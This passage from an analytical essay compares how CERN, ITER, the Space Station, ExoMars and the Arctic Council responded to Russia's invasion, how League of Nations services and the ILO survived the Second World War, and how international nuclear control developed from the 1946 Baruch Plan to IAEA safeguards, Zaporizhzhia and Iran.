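| CERN | Five-year agreement with Russia; either side can decline to renew it | Russian staff, running costs and some parts for upgrades | Let the agreement lapse | Cooperation with Russian institutes ended on 30 November 2024 |
| ITER | Members can leave but cannot expel each other | Each builds components that no other member supplies | Carry on | Russia still a full member in December 2026, with deliveries continuing |
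| Space Station | Any partner can leave with a year's notice | Russian propulsion, American electricity | Carry on, and exchange crew seats | Russia committed until 2028, the others until 2030 |
| ExoMars rover | Agreement between two space agencies | European rover, Russian lander and rocket | Suspended in March 2022, ended that July | Launch planned for 2028 with American help |
| Arctic Council | Declaration with no terms for exit or expulsion | No shared hardware; Russia has about half the Arctic coastline | Seven members paused their work with Russia | Working groups include Russia again, mostly online |

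CERN needed to do little to end its cooperation with Russia. Russia had never been a member state, but it had observer status and a 2019 cooperation agreement. Such agreements renew automatically every five years unless one party gives six months' written notice (CERN, 2023). The CERN Council, which represents the member states' governments, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. In June it announced that it did not intend to renew the agreement, while "leaving the door ajar" for later cooperation, as CERN's director-general put it (Research Professional News, *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*). The Council confirmed the decision in December 2023, and the agreement expired in November 2024.

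The slow timetable limited the disruption. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before the invasion. By late 2024, fewer than 500 remained with Russian institutes, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. Around 90 others had found posts elsewhere that let them continue working with CERN. The roughly 100 doctoral students who had to leave could use CERN's data for another year to finish their theses.

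CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running costs and 50 million francs' worth of equipment promised for upgrades. This was manageable for a laboratory that spends more than a billion francs a year. CERN shut down the collider in June 2026 for four years of upgrades, as Миронов (2026) reports in *ЦЕРН сообщил о завершении научных работ на Большом адронном коллайдере*.

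The exclusion is narrower than the one in the 1920s, when conference organisers generally shut out German scientists because they were German. CERN's rule applies to institutions, so a Russian physicist with a job at a German university can still take part. Physicists at Russian institutions can still read new papers online on the day they appear, which makes a repeat of the 500-day delay unlikely, but they have lost access to the machine and regular contact with the people who use it. Iaria and colleagues think such contact still matters a great deal, because the hard part today is recognising the important work among millions of papers. Young scientists may lose the most. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist from Dubna near Moscow, told Physics Today that students without such opportunities may turn to China or use their skills for the Russian military.

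CERN made one large exception by keeping its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, which is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries. The two can continue existing work but may not start new joint projects. Critics point out that Russia provides nearly 80% of the institute's budget and 93% of its staff. CERN thus treated the institute differently from another in Russia that does similar physics, largely because the institute has an international charter.

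**ITER**, the international fusion project, has kept Russia as a member despite EU sanctions. Its founding treaty of 2006 has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Any member except the EU, which hosts the project, may now withdraw, but it would still owe its full contribution to construction. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. According to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, when members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 how to end Russia's role, the EU's energy commissioner replied that a state can leave only by its own choice.

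ITER's members contribute mostly parts, which they build at home and ship to France. Europe covers 45% of the construction cost and each of the other members about 9%. Russia's share includes pieces of the reactor's inner wall, devices for heating the fuel, and components that must withstand the most intense heat. According to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026), ITER's deputy head for science, Alain Bécoulet, said in December 2026 that no other member supplies any of these and that the project would stop without them. He was a guest at a Russian government-backed congress in St Petersburg, so he was unlikely to call Russia dispensable. But the dependence he described follows from how the members divided the work.

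This way of paying also gives Russia reasons to stay in ITER. Мулько's *Фальков отметил объединительную роль проекта ИТЭР в отношениях между странами* (2026) reports that Russia's science minister said in July 2026 that 90% of the country's contribution is work by Russian companies and research teams. Most of the money is therefore spent at home, and ITER orders paid for a new Russian plant that makes superconductors. If anything, Russia's involvement is growing. Sputnik's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026) reports that the head of the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre, said in December 2026 that Russians would take up several posts in ITER's management.

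The International Space Station is the clearest case of mutual dependence. Russian engines provide most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of the electricity on the Russian side. The 1998 agreement that governs the station lets any partner leave with a year's notice. In July 2022 the head of Roscosmos said Russia would leave after 2024, but it never gave notice. That same month NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members, so that both sides of the station would still have trained staff if one country's spacecraft were grounded. In 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

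ExoMars had similar technical ties but a very different outcome. Its European rover was to launch on a Russian rocket and reach the surface on a Russian lander. ESA's council suspended the project in March 2022, six months before the planned launch, citing the war and the sanctions. ESA then had to find new partners and pay for a new lander. NASA agreed in 2024 to provide the launch, braking engines and heaters, and the mission is now due to leave six years late. An earlier spacecraft from the same programme still orbits Mars with Russian and European instruments on board.

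**The Arctic Council** has no founding treaty. Eight governments created it by declaration in 1996, and it works by consensus. Russia held the chair when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The other seven members stopped attending meetings within days, and a few months later resumed only projects that did not involve Russia. Norway took over the chair in 2023. Working groups began meeting online with Russian participants in 2024, and all eight states agreed on a joint statement when the chair passed to Denmark in May 2025. The council has continued to exist legally throughout, but its work has continued only in part, and in-person political meetings have not returned to their old pattern.

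### Does shared hardware hold partners together?

A common explanation for these outcomes is that partners keep cooperating when each has built part of a machine that the others need, and that goodwill matters much less. CERN's experience seems to support this. Its agreement with Russia ended even though Soviet and then Russian institutes had cooperated with the laboratory since 1967, and many CERN physicists believed that science should keep channels open between enemies. Cooperation on ITER and the Space Station, where neither side could easily carry on alone, survived.

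ExoMars is a serious problem for this explanation, because ESA ended the partnership even though the rover could not reach Mars without Russian hardware. Dependence evidently mattered less there than elsewhere. A finished rover can sit in a clean room for six years, at considerable expense, but a space station with people on board cannot wait for a new engine. The partners in ITER and the station both lacked a substitute that could arrive in time, and shared hardware creates that situation only in some projects.

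A country's leverage over a joint project also depends on whether its parts have already arrived. In the early 2000s Russia supplied CERN with brass components for one of its detectors, made from melted-down Soviet naval shell casings. They are still there, and Russia gained no leverage from them in 2022 because it could not take them back. ITER, however, was still waiting for major Russian parts. The most famous was a 200-tonne magnet coil, which should have left St Petersburg in May 2022 but sailed only in November because the EU had closed its ports to Russian ships. Euronews (2022) reported that a Russian ITER scientist said the reactor would not work without it. By this logic, Russia's leverage over ITER should weaken as it completes its deliveries.

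A rival explanation, which fits all five cases, is that the outcome depended on who made the decision. Russia was not a member of CERN or ESA, so their councils could end the cooperation without a Russian vote. It was a full member of ITER, the Space Station partnership and the Arctic Council, none of which has a procedure for expulsion. Membership alone would not have protected Russia, since the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, expelled it in March 2022 under a clause in its statute. But legal power cannot fully explain the outcomes. CERN's Council could also have ended the Dubna agreement but chose not to. ITER's other members could have stopped cooperating in practice without expelling Russia, as the seven other Arctic states did.

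Sanctions law may also explain why cooperation on ITER continued. Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war* reports ITER's exemption, and a European official told Science|Business soon after the invasion that no EU sanctions applied to fusion technology. But governments write these exemptions, so the law may only reflect a decision they made for other reasons. The EU was reluctant to sanction any part of Russia's civil nuclear industry. DW reports that Russian nuclear fuel helps generate nearly half the electricity in Slovakia and Hungary. ITER might therefore have been spared even if Russia's components had been easy to replace. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) describes the project as part of a wider exception for Rosatom and calls Russia's growing role in it during the war alarming.

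Cost, like hardware, helps explain which projects cut ties with Russia. CERN could replace Russia's contribution for a small fraction of its own budget. ITER, already late and over budget, would have had to find new manufacturers for parts that had taken years to make. ESA, however, accepted a large bill and a long delay, which shows that governments will sometimes pay a high price to leave.

Five cases are too few to rank at least four explanations with confidence. Shared hardware appears to help when partners have yet to deliver parts that nobody else can make soon and the work cannot wait. A treaty without an expulsion clause also helps, and ITER has both. Judging by the Arctic Council, a body with neither shared hardware nor a treaty can still survive if its work cannot be done elsewhere, though it may do much less of it.

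Dependence may also shrink over time, because it gives each side a reason to look for alternatives. Since 2022 NASA has used American cargo ships to raise the Space Station's orbit, a job it had left mostly to Russia. In 2024 it hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down at the end of its life.

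## The League of Nations' technical services and the International Labour Organization in the Second World War

Unlike the scientific bodies that had to decide about Russia in 2022, the League of Nations could not convene its member governments for most of the Second World War. They did not meet between December 1939 and April 1946, and from mid-1940 Axis or Axis-friendly territory lay on three sides of the League's headquarters in Geneva. Some of the League's expert work continued anyway, much of it from North America.

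The victors of the First World War had founded the League to prevent another one. Its political organs were an Assembly of all members and a smaller Council with permanent seats for great powers, both supported by a Secretariat of international civil servants. The League's technical services compiled economic statistics, reported epidemics and monitored the drug trade. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which drew up labour standards, belonged to the League system but had its own director, staff and governing body, where employers and workers sat alongside governments.

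### Geneva in 1939 and 1940

Germany, Japan and Italy left the League in the 1930s, and in December 1939 the League expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland. Each withdrawal reduced the League's income and forced the Secretariat to cut staff (Edwards 2013, *The Wartime Experience of the League of Nations, 1939-47*). By 1943 the Secretariat had lost about 85% of its 1939 staff.

As a precaution, the Assembly gave its administrative and financial powers to the secretary-general and a small budget committee, the Supervisory Commission, in 1938, and in 1939 it gave them the Council's powers as well (Mumby, 2022). Officials could therefore adopt a lawful budget without a meeting of member states.

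Joseph Avenol of France, the secretary-general who held these powers, wanted to keep very little of the organisation going. In mid-June 1940, as France collapsed, he asked all staff who were thinking of leaving to resign by the end of the month. On 4 July he wrote to the new French government at Vichy, offering his support and, if it wished, his resignation. The government welcomed the resignation. Avenol left at the start of September, after proposing that the Secretariat close completely at the end of the year.

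Historians disagree about what Avenol was trying to do. Mayer, in *The ILO during World War II*, writes that he hoped to rebuild the League around Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, Vichy France and Franco's Spain. Edwards, who worked from Vichy's records, concludes that he shared ideas of this kind with Vichy, which was not interested. She finds no evidence in those records or in his personal papers that he approached the Germans, and considers him an opportunist. His subordinates stopped cooperating with him. When he ordered League money moved from British and American banks to Switzerland, the treasurer, Seymour Jacklin, refused.

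Avenol's deputy, the Irish diplomat Seán Lester, took over and immediately needed a budget for 1941. The Supervisory Commission met in Lisbon because the Swiss government did not want it to meet at League headquarters. Spain turned Lester's delegation back at the border, so Norwegian diplomats carried the budget papers through and Lester took part by telephone. The Commission agreed a budget for the Secretariat that was less than a third of that for 1939.

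The League's institute for intellectual cooperation, in Paris, had no evacuation plan. As the Germans advanced, its director gave the staff three months' leave and flew to the United States. The institute's work stopped, and a German official later took some of its files.

### The moves to Princeton, Washington, London and Montreal

The Economic and Financial Organisation was the League's largest technical service, with 65 staff in 1938. In June 1940 Princeton University and two neighbouring research institutes offered it free offices. Avenol refused at first, saying that he could not move one service unless the whole League had to leave Geneva. He later objected that the invitation was private, and that without official American recognition the staff would have no standing to ask governments for information. Edwards thinks this concern was valid. Avenol agreed to the move on 28 June, the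 day after British diplomats pressed him to accept.

The United States had never joined the League, and Secretary of State Cordell Hull would not issue an official invitation because he doubted that Congress and the public would approve. Privately, the State Department and the White House supported the move to Princeton, as the historian Patricia Clavin explains in the Institute for Advanced Study's *The League of Nations at IAS*. Alexander Loveday, the director of the economic service, left Geneva on 6 August with seven senior colleagues. The group at Princeton grew from 11 officials to 35 by 1945.

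Private money for the economists was under discussion before the invitation arrived. On 5 June Frank McDougall, an Australian economic diplomat, wrote to Loveday about Avenol's proposed staff cuts and possible Rockefeller support (McDougall, 1940). The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1940* (1940) records a grant of $50,000 for two years of research, to December 1942. The foundation also paid out nearly $47,000 in 1940 from earlier grants for the League's economic research, so the research already relied on Rockefeller money before the move. At about 4.3 Swiss francs to the dollar, the new grant was worth about 108,000 francs a year, or around 3% of the Secretariat's 1941 budget, but it mattered far more to the research group, which then had ten people in Princeton and about six in Geneva.

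The two drug-control bodies, the Permanent Central Opium Board and the Drug Supervisory Body, opened a branch office in Washington in early 1941. The Board's eight experts served independently of their governments. The State Department was more receptive to the two bodies because the mission was small, the United States was already a party to many of the drug agreements, and a branch office did not need a vote in Congress.

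Jacklin moved the League's treasury to London in 1941. British officials had wanted the money out of Avenol's reach, and after Avenol left they still saw an advantage in having Jacklin nearby. From London, Jacklin could press the Dominions and the governments in exile to pay their contributions.

In June 1940 the ILO's director, the American John Winant, asked the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, for refuge, and Hull refused twice. US membership in the ILO made the request harder to grant, because Hull did not think Congress would approve the protections that an official international body would need. Winant turned to Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, and chose McGill University in Montreal, partly because the city had printers for both English and French. Forty officials of 18 nationalities, about 8% of the ILO's staff, went there. Vichy forbade French officials to work in a country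 at war, so the ILO's French staff had to stay in the United States, at least temporarily.

According to Mayer, about three-quarters of the ILO's income came from member governments in the Commonwealth, the United States, India and China. The ILO arranged for members to pay it directly instead of through the League.

### What continued and what stopped

In September 1941 a British minister told Parliament that League services were still working in Geneva, Princeton, Washington, London and Singapore (Hansard, 1941). Their work depended heavily on the information governments were willing to give them.

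The League's statistical work fared best. The League published its *Monthly Bulletin of Statistics* and *Statistical Yearbook* throughout the war. Governments at war became reluctant to answer its questionnaires, so the compilers relied more on official publications that reached the League's library in Geneva. The library received volumes from Japan, Hungary, Romania and the Soviet Union, and the German consulate in Geneva supplied those of the Third Reich.

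Princeton was safer than Geneva, but information was harder to get there. Ekbladh (2010) reports in *Exile Economics* that within months of American entry into the war, the economists were struggling with censorship and could not get reliable figures from the US government. Other Allies and even neutral states also withheld economic data. The League benefited from having people in both Princeton and Geneva.

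The Health Organisation's technical mandate gave its epidemic reporting limited protection once the data had military value. Reporting continued in Europe but collapsed in Asia. The organisation stopped its monthly and annual reports in June 1940 but kept its weekly bulletin, and it answered 84 requests for information from governments between November 1939 and January 1941. By 1941, well before the Japanese arrived in Singapore, British and French colonial authorities were withholding from its bureau there some health statistics that might reveal weaknesses to an enemy. The bureau closed in February 1942. Its director considered moving to India, where officials were just as worried about giving the enemy epidemic data, and went to Australia instead. He collected too little there to justify the expense, and the work ended that November.

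Drug control is the closest of these cases to verifying a dangerous technology. In peacetime the Opium Board monitored the movement of drugs and asked for an explanation when a country seemed to be accumulating too much of one. Its record-keeping survived the war better than its enforcement did. Many governments still sent figures on production and seizures, but they withheld sensitive information such as shipping routes, and the Board could not challenge those that broke the conventions. The Washington staff spent much of their time planning how to restore controls after the war and urging the Allies to tighten their own. In 1943 Britain and the Netherlands announced that they would ban opium smoking in their Far Eastern territories, which were under Japanese occupation at the time.

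The Assembly and Council did not meet, and the sections that served them on disarmament and the protection of minorities almost disappeared. Some expert committees still met. The economic and financial committees held a joint session in 1942, split between London and Princeton so that more members could attend.

The ILO did better. In October 1941 it held a conference in New York with 34 countries, 22 of which sent the usual government, employer and worker delegates. Too many members were missing for it to adopt binding conventions, so it passed resolutions instead. Meanwhile, many governments were relaxing their existing protections, and Edward Phelan, who had succeeded Winant, noted that workers regularly worked shifts of twelve hours or more. The ILO simplified the reports it required on existing conventions, and about 60% of governments replied.

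### What passed to the United Nations

By 1942–43 it was becoming clear that the Allies would create a new organisation instead of reviving the League. Delegates from 35 member states met in Geneva in April 1946 and dissolved the League. The United Nations bought its fixed assets, chiefly the Palais des Nations, for over 46 million Swiss francs. In August and September the UN and its agencies took over the economic, health and drug-control services. Mumby reports that most of the officials in these services became UN officials, many at the same desks. The last three League employees finished the paperwork in October 1947.

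From 1940 to 1946 the League's political organs survived legally, but their work did not continue. The work of its technical services, by contrast, went on after the League ceased to exist. The UN continued the League's statistical and economic research, and Ekbladh writes that it still does. The ILO took over the tribunal that heard employment complaints from League staff, and the tribunal later served much of the UN system.

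Clavin credits the Princeton economists with helping to establish the UN's relief administration in 1943, drafting plans for the monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, and advancing the trade liberalisation that led to the 1947 tariff agreement. Ekbladh says more cautiously that their ideas influenced the institutions that came out of Bretton Woods. Their studies were available to the people planning the peace, but it is hard to know how different the results would have been without them.

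The Asian epidemic network closed, the Paris institute stopped work, and the Secretariat lost hundreds of experienced people. Those who left in 1940 took their knowledge with them, and the Princeton group kept losing staff to national governments and new UN agencies.

### Why the ILO survived and the League did not

| | League Secretariat | ILO |
|---|---|---|
| Staff before the main cuts | 654 | 498 |
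| Wartime staff | 99 in 1943 | 70 in 1941, 143 in 1944 |
| Budget for 1941 | 3.7m Swiss francs, down from over 12m in 1939 | Just over 3m, down 60% since 1939 |
| General meetings during the war | None after December 1939 | New York 1941, Philadelphia 1944 |
| United States | Never a member | Member from 1934 |
| Outcome | Dissolved in 1946 | First specialised agency of the UN |

Neither a shortage of money nor size explains the difference. Both budgets fell steeply, and the larger secretariat was the one that closed, although Debre and Dijkstra found that large secretariats usually last longer.

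American membership is a more convincing explanation for the ILO's survival. The New York conference ended at the White House, where President Roosevelt called the ILO "an invaluable instrument for peace". Roger Makins of the British Foreign Office observed that the ILO was the only large international organisation through which the United States could cooperate, because joining the League was politically impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union would dominate the post-war settlement, but the United States had never joined the League and the League had expelled the Soviet Union. Soviet hostility alone would not have decided the League's fate, because the Soviet Union also opposed giving the ILO a place in the UN system and failed to prevent it.

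The two bodies also had different reputations, because the League had failed at its main task of preventing war, while nobody could blame the ILO for that. Many governments also wanted to promise their people better working conditions after the war. The 1944 Philadelphia conference gave them a declaration of social aims that later became part of the ILO's constitution.

Mayer, who worked for the ILO, gives its leaders much of the credit. Winant certainly acted faster than Avenol, but he left in 1941 to become US ambassador in London, and the ILO kept growing without him. The League had a much more committed leader in Lester and still closed. Good leadership probably helped the ILO get through 1940 but seems less important to what happened in 1945.

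The ILO may also have had a more loyal professional staff. *The Determinants of 'International Men'* (Kim and Gray, 2025) studied this using pension and personnel records for 1,255 people, 768 from the League and 487 from the ILO. In May and June 1940 each organisation gave its employees 24 hours to choose between having their contracts suspended and resigning, and paid compensation to those affected. Kim and Gray treat receiving this payment as a sign that someone had stayed despite the war, and examine which traits predicted it, allowing for nationality, sex, type of work and other differences.

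Staff who had previously worked for their home governments were less likely to stay, by about 9 percentage points at the League and 28 at the ILO. Each extra year of service raised the chance of staying by about 3 percentage points at the ILO but had no clear effect at the League. Swiss staff were much more likely to stay at both organisations, which is unsurprising since both were based in Geneva.

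These preliminary results give little support to the idea that a professional civil service saved the ILO. Government experience predicted departure in both organisations, although one survived and the other did not. The apparent effect of long service at the ILO is based on only 58 people, because complete information was available mainly for officials the ILO had considered important enough to have biographies. The payment is also an imperfect measure of loyalty, because it shows who was still employed in mid-1940, and many recipients then lost their jobs.

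The payment went to 39% of the ILO's staff and 25% of the League's. This difference may not reflect greater commitment at the ILO, because the League list has more names than the League had employees in 1939 and so probably includes people who had left before the war. The study is better evidence about why individuals left than about why an organisation closed.

### How independent were the exiles?

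Ekbladh argues that the League's economists had produced a view of the world economy for everyone, but that in exile at Princeton their work became a "handmaiden to U.S. postwar ambitions". The American state controlled what information they could see and recruited from the same small pool of experts. Their wartime audience was mainly American and Allied.

The way they came to Princeton supports his argument. In a letter to Lester, Sweetser (1940) describes a planning lunch there that included Walter Stewart, who was both a member of the Institute for Advanced Study and chairman of the Rockefeller Foundation's board, so the host and the funder were closely connected. More than a year before the United States entered the war, the Institute's director described his colleagues' sacrifices for their guests as part of the nation's "mobilization against the threat of war".

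The argument also applies to the ILO, although governments provided most of its money. American delegates at the New York conference proposed the resolution supporting the Atlantic Charter, the statement of war aims that Roosevelt and Churchill had issued that August, while the United States was still officially neutral.

The exiles also acted on their own convictions. Many wanted the Allies to win and thought that their organisations should help. Winant had appealed to Hull in the name of democracy, and Lester, although he came from a neutral country, considered it immoral for the League to be neutral. Loveday wanted to prevent another depression like the one he blamed for the rise of dictatorship. His aims overlapped a great deal with American aims, so it is difficult to separate American influence over the group from agreement between the two.

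A safe host was more important than private money, which was essential to some of the Princeton research but does not explain why the ILO, the treasury and the drug-control bodies survived. Canada was at war and the United States was not, but both were far from the fighting and friendly to the people they took in. Moving to these countries, however, made the League less useful as a meeting place for neutral and warring countries, a role no Allied agency could fill.

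Staying in neutral Geneva did not guarantee independence either. In July 1940, under pressure from the Swiss government, Avenol moved the remaining Secretariat staff into the library wing to make them look less significant to the Germans.

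## International control of atomic energy, from the 1946 proposals to the present safeguards system

The League's drug-control bodies went on collecting statistics through the Second World War, but they could do little about governments that broke the rules. In 1946 the United States proposed much stronger control of atomic energy, under an international authority that would own the dangerous plants. The Soviet Union refused. Governments eventually built an inspection system close to one that the American planners had considered and rejected.

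### What the authority would have owned

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; and three company executives. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

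The consultants unanimously rejected their starting point, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that work on peaceful atomic energy and on bombs is the same for much of its course, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to judge what the government meant to do with the product. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. Good scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research would not recognise new ways of cheating. The consultants thought national rivalry was the main difficulty, because suspicion of a neighbour is itself a reason to start a secret programme.

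The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits. It would also run the mines, the refineries, the separation plants and any reactor that could make bomb material in quantity. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives. Governments could run small research reactors and, later, power stations under licence, with fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it hard to use in a bomb.

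This would have made inspection much easier, because a national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose and inspectors would only have to find it. The Acheson–Lilienthal report also recommended spreading the Authority's plants among countries, so that no government would gain a large advantage by seizing the ones on its own soil.

### The order of steps and the veto

The Authority would have taken over raw materials first, then industrial plants, and explosives last. The United States would have released its secrets in a similar order. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release, needed just to discuss the plan, might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The committee also stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset.

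Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and added punishments for five offences, including possessing a bomb illegally and obstructing the Authority's work. Once the controls were working and the punishments were settled, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over what it knew.

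Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto a punishment. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block action against itself. He thought there would be no time for argument, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with a treaty that reversed the order. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require governments to destroy existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and international controls could follow later.

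On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), who covered the meeting, wrote that Gromyko still objected to losing the veto. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The commission stopped work in 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test, and the General Assembly dissolved it in 1952.

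### Why the plan failed

The simplest explanation is rivalry. Stalin had put the Soviet bomb project on an emergency footing in August 1945 and may have been unwilling to accept any plan that would stop it. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The United States also showed little sign of disarming. It tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was discussing the plan.

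The plan may also have failed because it was badly designed, and critics who say so usually mean the veto clause. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic" on the day of the speech. The Authority would also have decided by majority vote, and the Soviet Union expected the United States to control the majority, a complaint that Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) repeats. Baruch may have gained little from the clause, since punishing a great power over an atomic bomb would probably have meant war whatever the voting rules. Even without the clause, the plan would have put Soviet mines under foreign ownership and foreign managers in Soviet plants, and it is hard to imagine Stalin agreeing to that.

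Each plan required one side to go first, and better drafting could not have solved that problem. Under the American plan, foreign geologists would have surveyed Soviet territory while the United States went on making bombs, and the Soviet government would have had to trust a later US president and Senate to give them up. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs and then relied on a promise that nobody could check. Whichever side moved first stood to lose a great deal if the other stopped halfway, and no outside power could make either of them finish.

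Disagreement over the order of steps explains why both sides refused, which the veto does not. That disagreement came partly from rivalry, because close allies would have worried much less about the order. And if Stalin wanted a bomb on any terms, no order would have satisfied him.

### Why the same rivals built an agency and a treaty

President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for an atomic agency avoided the problem by leaving both countries' weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss it unless the United States renounced the use of atomic weapons, but later dropped this condition and helped draft the statute. An international conference approved the text on 23 October 1956, the day the Hungarian uprising began, and the IAEA came into being in July 1957.

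The new agency was much weaker than the Authority proposed in 1946. It promoted nuclear power and inspected only what governments agreed to submit. The Soviet Union opposed strong safeguards until around 1963, and the first rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors.

By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the Soviet leadership particularly feared that West Germany would be next. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the two governments put forward identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to pursue disarmament. All other members gave up the right to have them and accepted IAEA safeguards. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia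 in August 1968 delayed American ratification, but the treaty took effect in 1970.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain this cooperation as collusion. Both superpowers wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb and could do so more effectively together. A superpower loses influence when a smaller state, even an ally, acquires nuclear weapons. But neither superpower would want to restrain its own allies while its rival's allies were arming, so common rules and inspectors who reported to both helped.

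The superpowers' treatment of their allies supports this theory. The Soviet Union stopped helping China's bomb programme in 1959, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon theirs in the 1970s. The theory explains the role of smaller states less well. Ireland began campaigning for a non-proliferation treaty in 1958, and many countries without the bomb had good reason to want their neighbours not to have it.

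A common objection is that the treaty created a cartel that protects its members' privileges without making them less dangerous to each other. World stockpiles kept growing until the mid-1980s, and separate agreements set the limits on US and Russian arsenals. The members still cooperate to protect their position. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific disarmament commitments from that year's draft. Flatoff and Kimball are from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such commitments, but the UN's summary of the drafts also lists many such deletions.

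The objection is correct that the treaty did not end the superpowers' rivalry. But the arrangement was better suited to continuous governance than the Baruch Plan because it could operate while the superpowers were still threatening each other, as long as they agreed on which other states to restrain.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the IAEA checks the declaration. At a plant that handles material in bulk, the operator regularly takes stock and works out a balance:

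*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

With perfect measurement and no losses, the result would be zero. In practice it never is, and inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the difference. They compare the difference with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could possibly make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

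In a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The consultants of 1946 had foreseen this kind of problem, which material accounting alone cannot solve. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras, take their own samples, and compare the building with its declared design to check for unexplained pipes or rooms. Inspectors visit more often when a state could more easily turn the material into a weapon, usually once a month for highly enriched uranium.

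These checks cover only what a state has declared. The 1991 Gulf War exposed this weakness. Inspectors discovered afterwards that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the IAEA regularly visited its declared sites. The Agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state reports on more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors into more places, including some that hold no nuclear material.

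The Agency has no power to punish a state, but if its 35-member Board of Governors finds one in breach, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies. The great powers agreed there between 2006 and 2010, when Russia and China voted for six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme.

### The Zaporizhzhia plant

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The IAEA has kept staff there since September 2022. Its job there is mainly nuclear safety, which is separate from checking that nobody has diverted nuclear material. According to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026), the six reactors produce no electricity but still need it to keep their fuel cool.

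On 25 November 2026 the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant lost its last working external power line, reportedly because of military activity, and switched to diesel generators. It was the 28th such loss of the war. The IAEA negotiated a local ceasefire, its ninth, which took effect on 5 December. Workers repaired the line while an IAEA team watched, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). A few days earlier the plant had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March.

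Inspectors have worked for more than four years at a plant that one warring country took from the other. The Agency has also brokered ceasefires, a role no government planned for it in 1957. Both sides have reasons to accept the Agency's involvement. Neither would benefit from a meltdown, and each may want a witness because it accuses the other of endangering the plant. The Agency's presence has made repairs possible, but the plant is still not secure. The Agency cannot make either army stay away from the power lines, and 28 failures are a poor safety record.

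### Iran since 2021

In Iran, governments reduced inspections in several steps, and the first came before the bombing.

| Date | Event | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol | Declared nuclear sites only; no access to centrifuge workshops |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | None; the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety |
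| September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo | By November, almost all undamaged facilities in Tehran, but no bombed sites |
| 20 November 2025 | The IAEA's board demanded information on the uranium; Iran ended the Cairo agreement | Still no bombed sites |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked again | None |
| June 2026 | Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant | Bushehr only |

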